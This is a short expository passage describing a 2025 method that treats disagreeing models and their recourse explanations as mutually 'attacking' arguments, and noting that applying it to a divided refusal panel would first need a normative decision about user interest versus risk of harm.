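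Computer scientists have also tried to resolve disagreements by treating them as arguments. *Argumentative Ensembling for Robust Recourse under Model Multiplicity* (2025) covers cases where several models disagree about the same person, such as a loan applicant, and each has its own explanation of what would change the result. The method treats conflicting models and explanations as "attacking" one another and selects a set without internal conflicts. The simplest version guarantees that the selected models agree and that the explanations work for them, but not that the majority of models prevails. The method combines predictions rather than people's norms, so to use it on the refusal panel, a developer would first have to decide whether a user's interest in an answer defeats a given risk of harm, the question that divided the panel 60 to 40.
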